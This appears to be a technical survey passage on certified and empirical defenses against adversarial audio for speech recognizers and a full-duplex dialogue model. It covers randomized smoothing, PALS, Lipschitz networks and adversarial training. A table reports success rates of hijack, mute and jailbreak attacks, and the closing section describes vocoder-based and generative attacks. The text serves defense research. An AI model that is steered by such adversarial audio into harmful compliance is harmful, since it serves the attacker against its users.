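A smoothing radius applies to the representation that received the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* compares noise on the waveform with noise on the log-mel features that a network computes from it. Equal radii in these two representations can cover quite different changes. A given small shift in a log-mel feature corresponds to a fixed percentage change in the energy of one frequency band, so it allows a much larger change to the waveform in a loud band than in a quiet one.

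The paper tested a convolutional network on one-second spoken commands and five-second environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. With waveform noise at σ = 0.02, the network correctly classified and certified 92.10% of the commands and 65.53% of the environmental sounds. With log-mel noise at the same σ, the figures were 91.59% and 68.42%. The log-mel certificates do not cover a ball of perturbed waveforms, so their higher figure for environmental sounds does not mean that adding noise to the features is the better choice.

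For the spoken commands, the median certified perturbation had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 66 decibels. If a recording's peak is ten times its root-mean-square amplitude, this is equivalent to changing every sample by an amount 86 dB below the peak. The median radius, 0.06397, is exactly the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.02. So for at least half of the certified commands, every noisy copy evidently got the same label, and the number of copies, rather than the network, limited the radius.

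The environmental sounds have the same median radius but a signal-to-noise ratio of 73 decibels. The paper attributes the difference to the energy of the waveforms. Since it scales all recordings to the same average loudness, the seven-decibel gap comes entirely from one set of recordings being five times as long.

Clipping the samples to between −1 and 1 after adding noise lowered the certified share of commands from 92.25% to 80.05% at σ = 0.0025. The certificates remained valid, but they apply to the classifier with the clipping step included. The recordings appear to have had a root-mean-square amplitude of 1. If so, clipping cut off much of the speech itself, which probably explains most of the drop.

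### Smoothing inside a dialogue model

Shamsaie and Modarressi add the noise later. They study a model, built like the dialogue system Moshi, that listens and speaks at the same time. Its encoder turns the user's audio into 12.5 vectors per second, and a quantizer replaces each vector with the closest entries from fixed lists. Their method, PALS, adds noise to the vectors just before the quantizer.

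A quantizer is awkward to relax because its output jumps from one entry to another. Randomized smoothing still applies, because the formula for R does not require f to be continuous.

PALS also adds more noise in the directions where the vectors vary more, so the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. This increased the share of decisions certified by up to ten percentage points compared with equal noise in all directions.

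With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.616. The smoothed model certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. A "decision" is the category, out of nine broad ones, that another language model assigns to the model's reply, so the certificate does not guarantee the reply's wording.

To express the radius as a change in audio, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate how strongly the encoder amplifies perturbations. The radius converts to about −26 dB relative to the threshold at which the user's own speech would mask the added sound. The quietest attacks they tested were at −20 dB, twice that amplitude, and the loudest were at 0 dB. The −26 dB figure is an estimate because the conversion relies on the 95th percentile of measured amplification. The proof covers only the encoder's vectors.

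### Networks with a built-in limit

Researchers can avoid both relaxation and voting by designing a network whose output can change only so fast. Brau and colleagues call these Lipschitz-bounded networks, and SortNet and LipShiFT belong to the same family. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L and its top score leads the next by a margin M, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to

M / (√2 · L)

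can change the prediction. One run of the network gives M, and L is known in advance, so the certificate costs almost nothing extra and is not probabilistic.

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Twelve layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 could together stretch them by up to 130. Designers therefore usually keep each layer's constant at 1, for example with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. To get such matrices, or close to them, they can add a penalty that pushes the weights toward orthogonality, compute orthogonal weights from unrestricted parameters, or use an optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices. Training also has to enlarge the margins, because otherwise the certificates will be correct but cover only perturbations too small to matter.

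This approach depends on architecture even more than relaxation does, because every layer has to stay within the limit. Standard attention doesn't, because its scores multiply the input by itself, and the slope of a product like x² grows without bound as x grows. Layer normalization can amplify a change enormously when the entries of a vector are almost equal. Substitutes exist for both, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and most leading speech encoders rely on attention.

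The speech front end also causes problems. Suppose it computes log(s² + c), where s is a Fourier value and c is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The steepest slope of this function is 1/√c, so with c = 0.000001, the front end alone can amplify a small change in s by a factor of 1,000.

One can instead leave the large encoder unchanged and control only a small classifier on top of it, as *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* does for language detection. If the encoder's output h changes by δ, the margin falls by at most 2B‖δ‖₂, where B is a sum of weight norms computed from the trained classifier. The prediction therefore cannot change if ‖δ‖₂ is less than the margin divided by 2B. The guarantee for the waveform divides this threshold by the encoder's Lipschitz bound, so it is weaker when that bound is large. The certificate covers only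 the language label, and the decoder could still output different words.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training needs only gradients, so it can be used on networks with recurrence, attention or smooth activations. Olivier and Raj noted that its drawback for speech is the time strong attacks take.

The usual compromise is to train on a weaker attack. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained with ten PGD steps but evaluated with attacks of 1,000 steps and five restarts. Training took 3.4 times as long as usual, whereas the worst increase Dettmer and colleagues saw was tenfold.

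The table shows how the defenses performed when the perturbation could reach the masking threshold. A hijack forces the model to give a reply the attacker chose, a mute attack silences it, and a jailbreak gets it to comply with a harmful request. Input smoothing is Olivier and Raj's approach. The last column gives WER without an attack.

| Defense | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
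| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.4% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 8.3% |
| Input smoothing | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training did better than input smoothing on every measure, and the finished model needs no extra computation to run. PALS did better still, though training took only 1.4 times as long. During training, PALS adds noise to the audio and to the encoder's vectors and penalizes the model if its output changes, without running any attacks. The version in the table runs once per input, without noise, so the certificates for the smoothed version do not apply to it.

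These results are for a dialogue model, and a speech recognizer might behave differently. They also come from the inventors of PALS, though the inventors did let the attacker know about each defense. Attacks on this model have to approximate gradients through the quantizer, and a better approximation could raise their success rates. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a new defense holds up against known attacks, then weakens when someone improves or just retunes those attacks.

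### Attacks that do not rely on faint noise

All these defenses assume that the attacker makes only small changes to the waveform. Newer attacks change the speech itself. One from 2026 alters the features that a self-supervised speech model computes from a recording, then turns them back into sound with a vocoder. The attacker needs no access to the target recognizer. Examples built using a small version of Whisper also fooled other recognizers, including some trained for robustness.

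*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) uses a similar approach to find errors in recognizers. Its method, GATAS, adjusts the vectors that represent individual speech sounds inside a text-to-speech model to search for audio that still sounds natural and close to the original but that a recognizer transcribes with a different meaning.

One can still treat the difference between the original and new waveforms as a perturbation, but it may be very large. For example, delaying a 500-hertz tone by one millisecond inverts its waveform. The difference then has twice the tone's amplitude, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 decibels, yet the tone sounds the same. Certificates at 60 or 80 decibels do not cover perturbations this large.

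*Position* warns that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks if users expect more protection than a certificate gives. To cover a larger change, researchers first have to describe it with a few numbers, as they have done for volume. It is much less clear how to do that for every recording a listener would accept as the same sentence.
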